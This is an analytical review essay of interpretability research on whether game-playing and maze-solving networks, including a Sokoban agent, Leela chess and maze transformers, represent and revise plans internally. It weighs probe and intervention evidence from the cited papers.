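The Sokoban network stands out because researchers can read its plan at every tick and watch it change. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks on an unchanged board. At each tick, they used their one-square probes to decode the plan from the last layer and compared it with what the agent and the boxes later did. The F1 score rose over the 15 ticks for both the boxes' routes and the agent's.

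Bush and colleagues treat this score as a measure of the plan's quality, but it measures how well the plan matches the agent's later behaviour. If the agent later pushes a box into a corner and loses the level, a plan that includes that mistake scores well. The score could rise even if the plan drifted at random, because a plan decoded just before the agent acts has had less time to drift away from what the agent does. The rise shows that the plan changes and settles. The claim that the plan also improves rests on separate behavioural evidence that agents given time to think solve more levels.

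Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well the probes worked and how many extra levels the agent solved when given time to think. The two measures rose together, but many things improve together early in training, so this correlation is only weak evidence of a link between them.

Individual levels show how the plan changes between ticks. In one level, the plan after the first tick sends a box along the shortest route to its target, but that route requires pushing the box left, and the agent can never get into position to do so. One tick later, the plan sends the box along a longer route. When the plan sends two boxes to the same target, the network can also correct this within a single tick. Some revisions take several moves rather than a tick or two.

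These are revisions of a represented plan, and in each case the new plan avoids a flaw in the old one. But Bush and colleagues inferred what prompted each change by looking at the level. They have better evidence of the cause from levels where they created the problem themselves. When the agent was partway through the level, they added a wall that blocked an obvious route between a box and a target, and the agent's plan changed to go around it. This still leaves some doubt about whether the network revised its old plan or built a new one from the changed board. Tracking the parts of the plan that the wall didn't affect would help to decide.

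More ticks don't always improve the plan. Bush and colleagues ran the network on boards from which they had removed the agent, so nothing could move. The network still planned routes from boxes to targets, but on some of these boards the plan disappeared completely after many more steps. The researchers have no explanation for this. Unlike a search program, which would normally keep a solution once it had found one, the network keeps its plan only as long as the repeated updates maintain it. A board without an agent is also unlike anything in the network's training.

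Bush and colleagues also suggest that the agent refines its plan from layer to layer within a tick, because probes do about equally well on all three layers. This seems to me the wrong evidence, since probes would do equally well if the layers all held copies of one plan. If the agent steadily refined its plan, probes should do noticeably better on the later layers.

### Plans that change faster while the agent waits

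The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They argue that the agent does this to give itself more time to compute.

To test this, they compared steps inside cycles with steps outside them, taken from other episodes at the same point in time. These figures come from hard levels:

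| | During cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the box plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Average gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Average growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The plan improves 60 per cent faster during cycles, but it also starts out worse, so it has more room to improve. It is about 49 points short of a perfect score in cycles and 32 points short outside them. The gain of 0.96 points during cycles closes 2.0 per cent of the gap, and the gain of 0.60 points outside them closes 1.9 per cent. On this rough calculation, the network may be revising its plan at the same pace in both cases. Matching the steps by the plan's initial quality, as well as by time, would settle whether it is.

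The evidence that the agent walks in circles to gain time is stronger than the evidence that it computes faster while circling. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75 per cent of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced cycles with the same number of steps of standing still, and in at least 60 per cent of levels the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. The extra ticks therefore seem to matter more than the circling itself.

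They also compared the waiting time a level needs with the number of positions the A* algorithm examines on it, and found no correlation. Levels that needed more waiting tended to have longer solutions. Both results make sense if each tick lengthens routes all over the board at once, because the number of ticks should then depend on how long the routes are, not on how many positions a conventional program would visit. The lack of correlation with A* is evidence against a step-by-step imitation of that algorithm, but not against search in general.

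### Leela's preferences from layer to layer

Leela has no recurrent ticks, so any revision has to happen between layers. Sandmann and colleagues ran two versions of their tournament between the policies of different layers, which are numbered from 0 to 14. In one, each policy always played its top move, and in the other it sampled moves according to their probabilities.

| Policy read after | Elo rating, top move | Elo rating, random draw |
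|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 46 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 387 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 810 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 | 872 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 | 876 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 1,065 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 1,119 |
| Layer 14, the full network | 2,268 | 1,367 |

Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. The 89-point gain from layer 5 to layer 10 means that the layer-10 player should score about 63 per cent against the layer-5 player, a small gain for five layers of computation. The last three layers then add 1,151 points, whereas the late blocks of the image classifiers make small corrections. Leela's MLP output is also by far the largest in the last layer.

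Sandmann and colleagues then compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking, on 10,000 positions from computer chess games. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of move pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the final ranking is A, B, C, D and a layer's ranking is B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs agree and τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A value of 0 means the two rankings agree on half of the pairs. In Leela, τ is negative in the early layers and stays low until about layer 12, where it rises sharply.

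Entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, stays roughly constant meanwhile. A policy that gives three moves 70, 20 and 10 per cent has the same entropy whichever move gets the 70. Leela's policy typically stays about as concentrated, but on different moves. If Leela instead picked a top move early and kept raising its probability, entropy would fall and the ranking would barely change.

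The middle layers carry some information about Leela's final choice, since the median probability of that move starts near zero but climbs fairly steadily through them. Kendall's τ can miss this progress because it gives a pair of terrible moves as much weight as a pair of good ones. The researchers got almost the same result when they repeated the measurement using only moves that reach the top five at some layer, but over 15 layers that can still include many moves.

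### Whether the reordering is search

One example of the reordering is a mate-in-two puzzle that starts with a knight sacrifice. The lens ranks queen moves highest before the first layer, captures in the early layers, and checks by layer 9. At layer 12 the top move is a quiet rook move, and the sacrifice ranks first only in the final output. All the earlier top moves shown lose.

Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a progression through chess heuristics of increasing complexity, which fits the example well. The rook move doesn't look like an improved version of the check or a reply to a problem the network found in it. Each favourite could come from a different rule that the next layer's rules outweigh. A search program might also consider captures and checks first, but it would reject them because of where they lead. The lens can't show why a move lost its place, so the changing order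 is compatible with search but isn't evidence for it.

Part of the pattern may come from the lens. The policy head scores a move from only two squares, so it can't use what the network has computed about the third move until head L12H12 carries that information to the first move's target square. Leela's rating rises by 239 points at layer 12, more than over the previous six layers together. The plateau may therefore partly reflect useful computation that the lens can't detect. This can't be the whole explanation, since layers 13 and 14 bring even larger gains.

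The researchers tested the effect of keeping or removing certain constant terms in the later layers, and the share of puzzles solved changed by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. They decided against training a separate decoder for each layer because such decoders usually learn to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide any differences between it and the earlier layers. Training a decoder on a strong engine's preferred moves would avoid that problem, but the decoder might compute some of the answers itself.

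The network most likely combines heuristics that improve with depth and look-ahead whose results reach the policy head late. In some of the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead puts the right move first, but the last layers then displace it. The last layer also adds 598 points of playing strength, so the same late revision that makes the network fail these puzzles helps a great deal in ordinary games.

### What ticks and layers allow

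Leela applies more layers of computation per move than the Sokoban network, but the Sokoban network can keep computing by running more recurrent ticks.

| | DRC(3,3) | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with their own weights | 3 | 15 |
| Passes through them per action | 3 | 1 |
| Layers in sequence per action | 9 | 15 |
| Layers in sequence after five steps of waiting | 54 | 15 |
| Carries its state to the next action | Yes | No |

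When shown the same board again, a network without memory computes the same answer, but DRC(3,3) continues its plan from where it left off. It repeatedly extends routes using the kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues traced in *Path Channels*. Both the weights and decoded pictures of the plan therefore support the claim that this network repeatedly applies one operation to a represented plan.

Separate layers can also repeat an operation if training produces a copy of it in each layer, as it did in the tree-climbing transformer. The number of layers limits the number of rounds, even when the model merges sets of reachable nodes, which extends the search further per layer.

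Ticks remove that limit, but the network's reach is still finite. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that waiting longer made no difference on zigzag levels too large for DRC(3,3) with its original weights. A repeated operation has to preserve what earlier rounds produced, and on these boards the activation probably fades too soon.

Other versions of the Sokoban network help separate repetition within an action from repetition between actions. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in both DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times per action, and DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once per action. Both run nine layer computations in sequence, so planning doesn't seem to require reusing weights within an action. But both carry their state from one action to the next, and DRC(9,1) reuses its nine layers at each action.

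Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional residual network. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a ResNet has a plan that affects its actions, but their other main findings did not hold for the ResNet. A network can therefore represent and use a plan without the DRC's recurrent design, but the clearest evidence of a plan changing as the same weights are applied repeatedly still comes from DRC networks.

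## Networks that solve mazes

A network can run the same weights many times, improve its answer each time and solve problems far larger than any it trained on, without ever comparing two plans. Some networks that solve mazes seem to do this. Most mazes in this research have no loops, so only one route leads from the start to the goal. A simple method called dead-end filling can find that route without considering any routes along the way. It blocks every square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats this until no such squares are left. The squares still open form the route.

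### One maze, two methods

Suppose a corridor runs from the start through squares A, B and C to the goal. At B, a side passage leads to D, which has dead ends E and F on either side. Breadth-first search solves this maze by spreading out from the start one step at a time.

| Round | Dead-end filling blocks | Breadth-first search reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, F | A |
| 2 | D | B |
| 3 | Nothing (only the route is left) | C, D |
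| 4 | – | Goal, E, F |

Breadth-first search then traces the route back from the goal through C, B and A.

A network that used breadth-first search would represent two partial routes after round 3, one ending at C and the other at D. It would also represent each square's distance from the start, and some part of it would have to select the route that reached the goal. A network that used dead-end filling would represent only a shrinking set of open squares. Dead-end filling repeats one operation, as the fourth signature requires, but it revises a map, not a plan, and it doesn't compare C with D. If a wall separated C from the goal, the method would block C, then B, then A, and return no route.

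The two methods can look alike from outside. After round 1 of dead-end filling, C and D are both still open, and after round 2 only C is. An observer could easily mistake this for considering two candidates and choosing one. Either method could produce the result in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), where a recurrent network's output for one maze contains two routes from the start after four iterations and later only one.

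Breadth-first search and dead-end filling give different answers in mazes with loops. Removing the wall between C and F gives the maze two routes, one of four steps and one of six. Breadth-first search returns the shorter route. Dead-end filling blocks E and then stops, so its answer contains both routes.

### Recurrent networks that fill dead ends

In the post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a researcher at FAR AI describes training a recurrent convolutional network on 9×9 mazes, running it on a 33×33 maze and plotting its output at each of 40 iterations. The network appeared to mark the start and goal as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spread these marks along the corridors. The marks stopped at each junction until they had arrived from all but one of its passages. The junction then became positive if any of those marks was positive, and negative otherwise.

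This resembles how the Sokoban network abandons a dead end, but the maze network has no route to abandon, and at a junction with two positive passages it keeps both instead of making them compete. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that the network's range of goals is too narrow to be much use for studying more capable optimizers. The post's author later moved on to research on Sokoban.

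Results from one maze are weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 143,000 mazes in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They studied DT-Net, a trained network of the same design, and PI-Net, an implicit network, which solves for a state that its own update leaves unchanged and computes its answer from that state. Each network has 780,000 parameters and was trained on 50,000 loop-free 9×9 mazes.

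Given 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99, which has 121 times the area of a training maze. It handles new situations and does better with more time, two of the behavioural signs of planning that Guez and colleagues looked for. Yet its output matched that of dead-end filling exactly in 98.8 per cent of 143,000 mazes, which varied in size and number of loops. The two match even when the answer is wrong. When a maze has a loop, DT-Net leaves the loop in its solution, which a network searching for a single path would not be expected to do.

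The match with dead-end filling no longer holds when the start has more than one open neighbour. Dead-end filling still solves such mazes, but DT-Net's accuracy at 9×9 falls from 100 to 72 per cent, probably because every start in its training was itself a dead end. PI-Net's accuracy falls only to 94 per cent. On mazes with loops, PI-Net's answers usually look like those of dead-end filling with a few pieces missing, so they seldom match exactly.

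Knutson and colleagues compared only final outputs. *NeuralSolver* (2024) provides some internal evidence from another recurrent network. Plots of its hidden state suggest that the state settles first at the dead ends and last near the player. An intervention would be more convincing than these plots, and it would be easy to design in the small maze. If a researcher held E open inside the network, dead-end filling should leave the passage through D and E attached to the route, while breadth-first search should return the same route as before.

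### States that never settle

One might expect a network that has solved a maze to stop changing. Knutson and colleagues checked this by recording the hidden state u from iteration 3,001 to iteration 3,400 and measuring the size of each change:

r_j = ‖u_(j+1) − u_j‖

If the state has settled, r is 0. PI-Net always settled. DT-Net usually ended up alternating between two states, as it did in all 100 of the 39×39 mazes. This keeps r above 0, just as a single number that alternates between 2 and 5 has an r of 3 at every step. In a few mazes, DT-Net's state alternated between two loops of states.

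To count these cases, the researchers treated the states as a cloud of points and counted its clusters and the holes in them. A settled state gives one cluster with no hole, two alternating states give two clusters, and two alternating loops give two clusters with a hole in each.

None of this affected accuracy. DT-Net solved mazes while its state kept alternating, and PI-Net settled on every 69×69 maze but got some of them wrong. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found a similar failure in a Sudoku-solving network, which sometimes settles on a wrong answer. Many hidden states can give the same output, so the state can keep changing while the answer stays the same.

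Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with loops. Opening each wall with a probability of just 1 per cent greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. But the new networks performed worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could not match them to any algorithm.

IT-Net, a simpler implicit network, may be the most interesting of these networks. The version trained on mazes without loops handled loops better than the other networks trained on such mazes. In two examples with loops, IT-Net returned a single valid path, though one of the paths was longer than necessary. Something in the network reduces several routes to one, which makes it a better candidate than DT-Net for finding a selection mechanism, but the study did not test for one.

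*MazeNet* (2024) hints that training on mazes with loops may change the method a network learns. This recurrent network, based on the same design as DT-Net, connects several points in mazes that have loops because the researchers randomly removed walls. Its intermediate pictures show exploratory paths growing out from those points and strengthening once they connect. This looks much more like the growth of routes in Sokoban than like dead-end filling, though the evidence is again visual.

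### A network that tracks the cheese

A network can also represent its goal without representing a route to it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that steers an agent towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

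The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid. The researchers found by eye that 11 of them mark where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze and checked the agent's most probable action at the square where it must choose between the cheese and the corner. The action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

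Setting just one of 32,768 activations to 5.5 also often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The researchers measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps that lead to the chosen square, so two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 score √0.36 = 0.6. On 13×13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must track its location too.

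The edits are good causal evidence that the network uses the goal's location, but they don't show how it chooses a path there. An agent that planned a route to the cheese would respond to the edits, and so would one that simply favoured passages pointing towards it. The agent's behaviour gives some support to the second possibility. An agent comparing routes should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, but the straight-line distance helps predict whether this agent will go for it even after allowing for the number of steps.

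The cheese and the corner are the closest thing this network has to two candidates. However, Mini and colleagues identified channels only for the cheese, and they did not test whether support for one destination suppresses support for the other inside the network.

### Transformers that store a map

Other researchers have trained transformers on mazes written as text. The prompt lists the connected pairs of squares in random order, then the start and the target, and the network writes the route one square at a time.

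Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, found that linear probes could recover the maze's walls from the activations on a single token, the marker that opens the route. In their best network, jirpy, the probes were over 90 per cent accurate at the second layer, although squares along the edge are easier because the outer walls never change. In a smaller network, they found an attention head that attends mostly to squares one open step from the current one. They did not intervene on either the wall representation or the head.

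Jirpy's routes do not always stay within the walls that the probes can read. On 6×6 mazes, it reached the target 99.2 per cent of the time, but only 84.0 per cent of its routes were valid, so at least 15 per cent reached the target by breaking the rules, for instance by passing through a wall. It was also less accurate on the first step, where search would help most. It chose that step correctly in 86.7 per cent of mazes, compared with 99.2 per cent for a random later square before the end.

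*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) provided causal evidence for the map. The researchers studied two six-layer transformers, Stan and Terry, with about 19 million parameters each. In the first layer, some attention heads copy the two squares of each connection onto the semicolon that follows it. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections. Terry has one feature per connection, while Stan combines a specific feature with a general one that responds to semicolons.

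Switching on the feature for a missing connection can make the network route through that connection as if it existed. This worked in 35 per cent of cases in Stan. Adding connections worked better than removing them, but this comparison depends on Terry's results. Stan failed every removal test because the mazes with an extra connection to remove were longer than any it had trained on, and it couldn't solve them even without the intervention.

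Some of these edits come close to testing for search. In a loop-free maze where every square is connected, adding a connection always creates a loop and can open a second route. If the network then takes the new route, it has selected that route over the old one, which is still open. Spies and colleagues measured whether the network acted on the new connection, but did not check whether it represented both routes beforehand.

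The team had planned to look for this. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a post written before the results, lists several hypotheses, including that the network explores paths in parallel, discards dead ends and represents the squares it will visit. The team proposed a probe to test whether each square lies on the future path. The two papers concentrate on the map, although Spies and colleagues mention features involved in representing the path.

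Taufeeque and colleagues say that the maze studies by Ivanitskiy, Knutson and Mini show how networks represent concepts, but do not analyse the algorithm the networks learned. This is a fair description of Ivanitskiy's and Mini's work, but Knutson did test a specific algorithm, although only by its outputs.

### Newer recurrent models

The older evidence for maps still holds for the networks it came from, and *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites it as evidence about those networks. Recent research on a different network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), gives more reason to distrust probes for routes. The HRM has 27 million parameters and two recurrent states, a low-level one that it updates often and a high-level one it updates less often. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran it for 16 steps on 30×30 mazes.

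Most of the route was in place after the first update. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) also reports that, on mazes, the hidden states change most sharply at the first step. There is therefore little revision to study in the later steps.

Probes could decode from both states whether the predicted path was valid and whether it joined the start to the goal, with about 90 per cent accuracy by the last step. But removing the directions the probes found did no more damage than removing random ones. Replacing the whole low-level state with one from another maze did far more damage, cutting the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that this state carries the intermediate path. That may be true, but a state from another maze would also contain information about that maze's walls, so replacing it would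 do the same damage if the state held only a map.

The same doubt applies to *HRM-Agent* (2025), which trains a version of the model to move through mazes that change. Its hidden state settles faster when it carries over from the previous action, and the paper takes this as evidence that the state represents a path to the goal. The state would also settle faster if it stored a map, since most of the maze stays the same from one move to the next.

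*TACIT* (2026) goes further and argues that its network finds the whole route at once, unlike breadth-first or depth-first search. Its pictures show outputs at successive stages of training. They provide evidence about the order in which the network learned, but little about the steps it takes on a single maze.

### Which signatures researchers tested

| Network | Several candidates | Value estimates | Selection | Step-by-step revision |
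|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese network (Mini and colleagues) | Two destinations, but no test for routes | Not tested | Not tested inside the network | Not tested |
| Jirpy (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Valid next squares gain probability with depth, but no test on a plan |
| Stan and Terry (Spies and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
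| DT-Net (Knutson and colleagues) | Not tested inside; outputs match a method that has none | Not tested | Not tested inside; outputs keep loops | Found in the outputs, for squares and not for routes |
| PI-Net (Knutson and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Final states tested; they always settle |
| HRM (Rodrigues and Kang) | One path decoded, no test for alternatives | Not tested | Not tested | Tested; little change after the first update |

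The gaps are partly due to the mazes, which have no loops and therefore only one route between any two points. Even a network that could compare complete routes would not need to. Terry would be a good network to try next, because researchers can already add a connection to its internal map. They could add connections that open a second route about as long as the first, then look for both routes in the activations before the network writes its first step. If both are there, weakening the one it would normally write should make it write the other.

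## Networks trained on the records of a search algorithm

The maze transformers learned from correct routes and the Sokoban networks learned from rewards, so any search inside them would have developed without being taught. Researchers can also train a network on the output of a search program. This output can be a search trace, which is a record of the program's steps, or only the result, such as the best route or the move it would play.

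Training on a search program's traces or on its results can have three outcomes. The network may search in its output tokens, writing down options and ratings and reading them back. It may search in its activations without writing anything. Or it may have learned to give the program's answers without searching. Training on traces encourages the first outcome, though the network may also be able to search without writing. Training on results includes no examples of written search, so only the other two outcomes are likely.

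*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) uses "internal search" to mean a search tree that a language model writes out as text in a single call, and "external search" to mean a search in which a separate program calls the model many times. Neither term refers to search in the activations.

### A* as a sequence of tokens

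Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, trained transformers on traces of the A* algorithm. At each step, A* examines the position on its list with the lowest total of c, the steps taken from the start, and h, the estimated steps left, and adds that position's neighbours to the list. The trace records each time the program adds or examines a position, along with c and h. One of their examples is a 3×3 maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0):

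| Square added to the list | c | h | Total | Examined later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), the start | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| (1, 0), the goal | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |

After the trace, the network writes the route, which goes through (0, 1) and (0, 0). The square (1, 1) was a candidate that the program never used. Candidates, value estimates, selection and repetition are visible in the text. A network is therefore searching in its tokens if it writes such traces correctly for new mazes and bases its route on them. However, each token takes little computation in the activations. To choose the next square to examine, the network only has to find the lowest total among those it has already written.

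The networks learned this well. With a version of A* that always breaks ties the same way, they reproduced the trace and route without a single wrong token in more than 90 per cent of test mazes, although the sequences were thousands of tokens long. Networks trained only on mazes and their best routes did much worse when they had 100,000 examples or fewer. The gap was smaller on 200 Sokoban levels:

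| Training | Parameters (millions) | Solved (%) | Solved optimally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| Traces and solutions | 45 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Traces, then three rounds of shortening | 45 | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| Solutions only | 175 | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| Traces and solutions | 175 | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| Solutions only | 757 | 96.5 | 92.2 |

The margins of error are mostly around one point, so some of these differences mean little. A large enough network can evidently solve most of these levels without being trained on any traces.

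The rounds of shortening produced the Searchformer network. The researchers had the 45-million-parameter network write 32 traces for each training level and kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, provided it was shorter than the original. They then trained the network further on the new set. After three rounds, its traces were on average 26.8 per cent shorter than those of A* on levels the network solved optimally.

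Some of this saving could come from ties. When several positions have the same total, A* may examine the wrong one first, and keeping the shortest of 32 traces favours lucky choices that the network can learn to repeat. But A* can't skip a position whose total is below the length of the best plan. If Searchformer skips such positions, it must be using information that isn't in the written costs, and some of the evaluation now happens in the activations. The length of the traces doesn't show which of these happened.

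The experiments also don't show what a trace-trained network can do when it isn't allowed to write a trace. The solution-only networks were trained separately, so their performance shows only what a network can learn from solutions without traces. Lehnert and colleagues judged the networks by their written output, and the main paper reports no probes or interventions on activations.

### Learning from messy searches

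In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) left the ratings out of the text. Their task is Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 41, one solution is 5 × 7 + 2 × 3. The first step has 24 options, because the player can choose any of six pairs of numbers and any of four operations.

The researchers wrote 12 search programs, based on breadth-first and depth-first search, and recorded 500,000 of the programs' attempts, only about 57 per cent of which found a solution. They trained one 250-million-parameter transformer on the attempts, including the failures and the backtracking, and another on 500,000 correct solutions. The first solved 51.27 per cent of new problems and the second 25.73 per cent.

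This comparison favours the network that searches, because it can try many combinations in one response and is marked correct if a solution appears anywhere in it, while the other network was trained to write only one combination. The result is good evidence that searching in tokens helps, but it doesn't show that training on search records improved the computation inside the network. Gandhi and colleagues compare two separately trained networks, so their experiment also doesn't show how well the searching network would do without writing out its search.

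The training text omits the scores the programs used to choose between options, and this omission could still help researchers who look inside the network. One of the programs' two heuristics compares the target, 41 in the example, with the sum of the remaining numbers. Starting with 5 + 7 leaves 2, 3 and 12, which add up to 17 and miss the target by 24. Starting with 5 × 7 leaves 2, 3 and 35, which add up to 40 and miss it by 1. The training text shows which option the program explored, but not the 24 or the 1. If the network rates options this way, it must do so in its activations. A researcher could probe for the two numbers, change one, and see whether the network explores a different option.

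The written searches only loosely resemble those of any one program. On a scale where 1 means identical states, the highest overlap in states visited was 0.57, with a depth-first program that used the sum heuristic. The network may have blended several strategies, or it may use a heuristic of its own. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the networks solved 36 per cent of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve. Their method is still visible mainly in the text they write.

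### Board games with and without a written tree

Schultz and colleagues used both kinds of training. They first trained MAV, a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer, on text descriptions of positions in chess and three other games. MAV writes out legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning. For chess, it learned these estimates from Stockfish's ratings. The training data don't include the lines Stockfish examined to reach those ratings, so this is training on results.

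Unlike a standard policy network, MAV gives each move its own value. A network can learn to predict these values directly from the position, so they aren't evidence of search. The researchers estimate MAV's chess strength at 2923 Elo when it doesn't write out a search. Almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 of its test games had appeared in training, so it can't be recalling stored ratings for most of them, but it could still be applying learned rules instead of searching.

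Running MAV inside a conventional search program, Monte Carlo tree search, raised its rating within the researchers' own pool of players by 68 points with 100 simulations per move and by 340 points with 2,000. Search can therefore find a good deal that MAV's first answers miss.

The researchers then trained MAV further on a mixture of 60 per cent the original kind of data and 40 per cent written search trees, which followed up to five moves at each position to a depth of up to three. The network now writes its first ratings, explores the leading moves, rates the positions that follow, and passes the results back to choose a move. In one example, it first rates a move to d6 highest, but after exploring three options one step further it chooses a capture on g6, the only winning move. It plays better when prompted for a larger tree. In 99.6 per cent of 5,980 positions, its tree had the requested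 shape.

The first ratings show what the network does before it writes a tree. In the g6 example, whatever computation took place in the activations did not rank the winning move first, and the written search corrected this. Researchers could test whether learning to write trees also improves the computation in the activations by comparing the first ratings before and after the extra training. As a control, they could give a second network the same amount of extra training on ratings alone. Schultz and colleagues report no such comparison in the main paper, and no analysis of activations.

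### Dualformer without its trace

Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, tested one network both with and without a trace. They started from the same A* traces as Lehnert and colleagues but randomly dropped parts of them during training:

| Level of dropping | What the network sees before the plan | Share of maze training |
|---|---|---|
| None | The full trace | 45% |
| 1 | No record of which positions A* examined | 16.7% |
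| 2 | The costs are missing as well | 16.7% |
| 3 | 30% of the added positions are missing as well | 16.7% |
| 4 | No trace at all | 5% |

A control word at the start of the response determines whether the trained network writes a trace before the plan or only the plan. For each test maze, the researchers sampled 64 responses and counted a success if at least one contained an optimal route. The solution-only network has the same design but was trained without traces.

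| Maze size | Dualformer with a trace | Dualformer without a trace | Solution-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 99.6% | 91.8% | 72.0% |
| 20×20 | 98.9% | 90.9% | 56.3% |
| 30×30 | 97.6% | 80.0% | 30.0% |

Without the trace, Dualformer scores about 8 points lower on the smallest mazes and 18 points lower on the largest, but it still does far better than the solution-only network. In Sokoban, its score doesn't seem to drop. The published figure for optimal solutions without a trace is 97.3 per cent, which can't be right because only 94.8 per cent of levels count as solved. The two numbers may have been swapped, but either one is at least as good as the 94.5 per cent with a trace.

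Allowing 64 attempts exaggerates Dualformer's advantage in mazes. On 30×30 mazes, Dualformer found an average of 18.23 different correct routes per maze when it output no trace, against 1.86 for the solution-only network, so its attempts were more varied. When success required at least three optimal responses, Dualformer still led by 66.0 to 26.0 per cent.

Su and colleagues also report a quality score, 0.906 against 0.500, which they describe as an average over individual responses. But Dualformer gave three or more correct routes in only 85.7 per cent of the largest mazes, which limits such an average to about 0.86. The score may instead reflect the best response for each maze, so it doesn't show how good a typical response is.

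Even so, learning from traces clearly helped the network answer without them. One explanation is that the network carries out some of the search in its activations. Another is that learning to write traces taught it which squares connect and how far each is from the start, which would help it choose a route by any method. Su and colleagues suggest that Dualformer learned the structure of mazes while the solution-only network may have memorised plans. Memorisation is doubtful, because the solution-only network solved 54.1 per cent of the largest mazes and had seen none of them before.

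Training on partial traces improved performance as well as teaching the network to work in two modes. Su and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of complete traces and bare solutions, and Dualformer outperformed all of them, with or without a trace. When costs or positions are missing from the training text, the network has to predict the next step without them, which might encourage it to compute them internally or to make good guesses. The main paper has no experiments on activations that could distinguish between these two explanations.

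Dualformer's written search also fails on some kinds of maze that A* would solve. A version trained on 20×20 mazes with walls on 30 to 50 per cent of the squares solved essentially all new mazes of that kind. When walls covered only 10 or 20 per cent of the squares, it solved none of the 50 test mazes at each density, even when it wrote a trace. The researchers suspect that the description of a maze with few walls is too short for the network to handle.

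### Replacing written steps with vectors

If a network can write out its reasoning, training might gradually move that reasoning into the activations. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tried this with a method called Coconut. A language model normally turns its last activations into a word and reads that word as its next input. In Coconut, the model instead reads the activations themselves, a vector the researchers call a "continuous thought". The model could in principle hold several choices in one such vector, instead of committing to one as it does when it writes a word.

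Training starts with solutions written in full. Over later stages, continuous thoughts replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts only have to help predict that text and need not encode the steps they replaced.

These solutions contain the correct steps but no rejected options, so they are not search traces. If the vectors do hold several options, the model has learned this without being trained on search traces.

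The main test, ProsQA, describes a network of made-up categories in sentences such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and asks which of two categories something belongs to. To answer, the model has to find a chain of links. GSM8k consists of school mathematics problems. The table gives the accuracy of models based on GPT-2:

| Training | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
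| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut without the gradual stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |
| Gradual stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Gradual stages, with a filler token in place of the steps | 96.6% | 24.1% |

On ProsQA, nearly all of the gain comes from gradually removing the written steps. Models without continuous thoughts did about as well as Coconut, so Coconut's high accuracy there isn't evidence that the continuous thoughts carry out a search. They do seem to help on GSM8k, but that doesn't show what they contain.

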